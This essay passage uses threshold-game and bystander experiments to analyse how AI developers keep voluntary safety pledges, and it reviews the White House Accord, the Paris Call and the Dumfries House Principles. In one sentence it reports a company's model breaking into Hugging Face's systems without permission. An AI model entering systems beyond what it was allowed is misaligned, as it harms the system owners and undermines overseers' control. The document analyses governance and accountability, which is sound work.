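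In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether pledges still help when nobody knows how much the group must contribute. Players in groups of ten could contribute poker chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. They first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200.

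The uncertainty changes what each player gains by holding back. A player's first ten chips cost only ten cents each, but the next ones cost €1. Every chip that anyone contributes also earns each player five cents. Suppose the group is about to contribute exactly 150, and one player considers keeping a €1 chip:

- With a known threshold of 150, she saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short.
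- With an uncertain threshold, keeping the chip raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That costs her 15 cents on average, plus the five cents the chip would have earned her. She saves €1 and loses 20 cents.

In the second case, the ten players together lose €2 when she saves €1. All of them face the same temptation, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions fell sharply and disaster was almost inevitable. Players proposed ambitious targets, pledged less than the targets required, and then gave less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

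Nobody knows how many safeguards would prevent a catastrophic misuse of AI, so developers are closer to the groups with an uncertain threshold. On this evidence, we should expect some developers to make sincere pledges and then skip safeguards, since no single omission seems to matter much. Companies can, however, agree on an artificial threshold. For example, they could limit their shared warning system to members that pass a specified audit. A company that narrowly failed would then suffer a definite loss, as a player does in the game with a known threshold.

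### How far can students stand in for firms and states?

AI companies differ from the students Darley and Latané studied, so the 31% figure shouldn't be used to estimate how many companies would raise an alarm. A company can hire someone to watch for signs of danger, which the students couldn't do. Companies also deal with each other for years under their own names, so they have more reason to protect their reputations than anonymous students who meet once.

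Other differences make companies less likely to contribute than students. In the threshold games, the players who failed to pay lost money themselves, but if a plot succeeds, most of the harm falls on strangers, and the careless company may lose only some customers. A company that adds a safeguard may also lose business to a competitor, whereas a student loses at most the €40 that the experimenter gave her. States are even harder to compare with students, because a minister who promises to share intelligence may need the consent of a parliament, an army and an ally.

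The bystander experiments probably apply best inside companies. If twelve reviewers share a queue of flagged accounts, each may assume a colleague has dealt with a worrying account. A manager can prevent this fairly easily by assigning every account to one named reviewer.

The arithmetic of the threshold games applies more widely than their success rates because it depends on what an actor gains by holding back, not on whether the actor is a student. But it applies only if the payoffs are similar. A company whose directors care about the victims for their own sake may keep a safeguard even when the calculation favors dropping it.

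### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," usually called the White House Accord, with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough power, and to bring in outside evaluators. At each company, an independent board committee would review progress.

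Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though no one announced any means of enforcement. Mill would see no contradiction in that. The six chief executives made their promises to each other and to the public, so the other executives and the public can fairly reproach a company that breaks its word. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said developers were "moving together as one", which sounds much like an exchange of commitments in Collins's sense.

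The Accord deals mainly with models that break into computer systems without permission, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and much less with people who misuse models. Monitoring a model's capabilities could reveal that it would help a poisoner, but the reported terms don't specify what the company should do next. Trump told reporters that when people use the models to do harm, "we are going to nab them", and mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That leaves misuse mostly to the police, who would often act after it had happened.

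On December 3, officials and the six companies set dates for some of the promises. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Date | What each company is to do | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter | The companies "agreed" |
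| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The signatories "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

The last item is the weakest, though it is the one that would have somebody judge whether the company kept its other promises. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the dates binding, citing the news site Semafor, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

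If a company announces no process by December 31, reporters can say so the next morning. It will be much harder to tell whether a process is any good, because each company sets its own "minimum internal standards" and chooses its own auditor. The government's AI task force could ask to see the auditor's findings, and if one company hired a friendly auditor, the other five could complain. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might also break ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors.

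### The Paris Call

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is much more explicit about misuse. Governments, companies and researchers agreed to it on November 9 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories speak of a "collective responsibility" to protect the public, and accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

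Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups.

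The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Someone may have counted everyone at the meeting as a signatory, or the three may have signed slightly later, since the Call stayed open to new supporters. The difference matters in practice, because a company can't complain that Britain broke a promise it never made.

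The promises that bear on misuse vary a lot in strength:

- All the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive.
- Developers commit to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models "within their control". The second promise can't cover an open-weight model that the four plotters have already downloaded.
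- Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip out a model's safeguards, and the importance of addressing it.
- The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. They "recognize the value" of sharing signs of serious harm to come, including between companies, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.
- Governments commit to offer confidential channels for employees who want to report systemic risks.

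The fourth promise fits the invented case best, because the plotters' conversation is the sort of sign other companies need to hear about. But nobody has promised a particular kind of warning to a particular recipient by a particular time. O'Neill would say the supplier and the cloud provider still can't claim a warning from anyone. The fifth promise may be more useful at first. A reviewer whose managers ignored the conversation might be able to report it elsewhere, if her government has opened a channel and accepts that one plot counts as a systemic risk.

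The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks means of enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Call. The Chinese open-weight developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI signed neither.

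In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that the declaration will fail without regulators and people to follow it up, because voluntary promises have failed before. He does not object to the promises themselves. As evidence, he points to the families in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police.

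His point about follow-up is stronger than the one about penalties. A fine for breaking the Call would be useless if nobody was assigned to check whether a company had shared a warning. Someone with that job could do quite a lot without fines, for example by asking each company every three months how many warnings it had sent and received.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On December 4, King Charles III received AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles for AI, which came out of discussions led by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles are meant to give people values and limits against which to judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

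It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. That is weak evidence of a promise, since people also attend palace receptions for other reasons.

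The principles cover misuse only briefly. Under them, limits on biological weapons and on attacks against critical systems should require international agreement, and those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards should answer for it. These are sensible aims, but the principles don't identify who should negotiate the agreement or whom a careless developer should answer to, and they include no reporting requirements.

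The principles have more value on Sen's view than on O'Neill's. A journalist can now ask an executive who helped draft them which safeguards the company had before it released a dangerous capability, and the executive can't easily call the question unfair. Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said, as O'Neill could have, that engineers must turn them into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

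### Who would notice a broken promise?

Bovens's description of accountability can be applied to some of the ways in which companies might break these promises.

| Failure | Who could notice | Who could demand an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A company hires no auditor by December 31 (Accord) | The White House task force, and reporters if companies name their auditors | The task force, the other five companies, Congress |
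| A developer hides a known risk (Paris Call) | Its employees and outside evaluators | Governments that have opened channels for employees, co-signatories, customers |
| A company learns of a plot and warns nobody (Paris Call) | Only the employees who saw the evidence, until an attack happens | Co-signatories, and afterwards the police and the victims' families |
| A company builds a dangerous capability without safeguards (Dumfries principles) | Evaluators who test the model | Anyone may ask, but nobody has the task of asking |

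A missing auditor is the easiest failure to notice, but it would harm nobody directly. Failing to pass on a warning could lead to thousands of deaths, and outsiders would probably learn of it only from an inquiry. Signatories could make this failure easier to detect by keeping a log of serious warnings that records who made each decision and when, and by letting an outside evaluator read a random sample. The log would also protect a reviewer who raised the alarm if managers later denied it.

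Governments may have a chance to agree on something more definite in November 2027. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that month. The G20 includes the United States and China, which both stayed out of the Paris Call. If they won't accept penalties, negotiators could ask each government to name an office that receives warnings about misuse at any hour, and to publish how quickly it responds.
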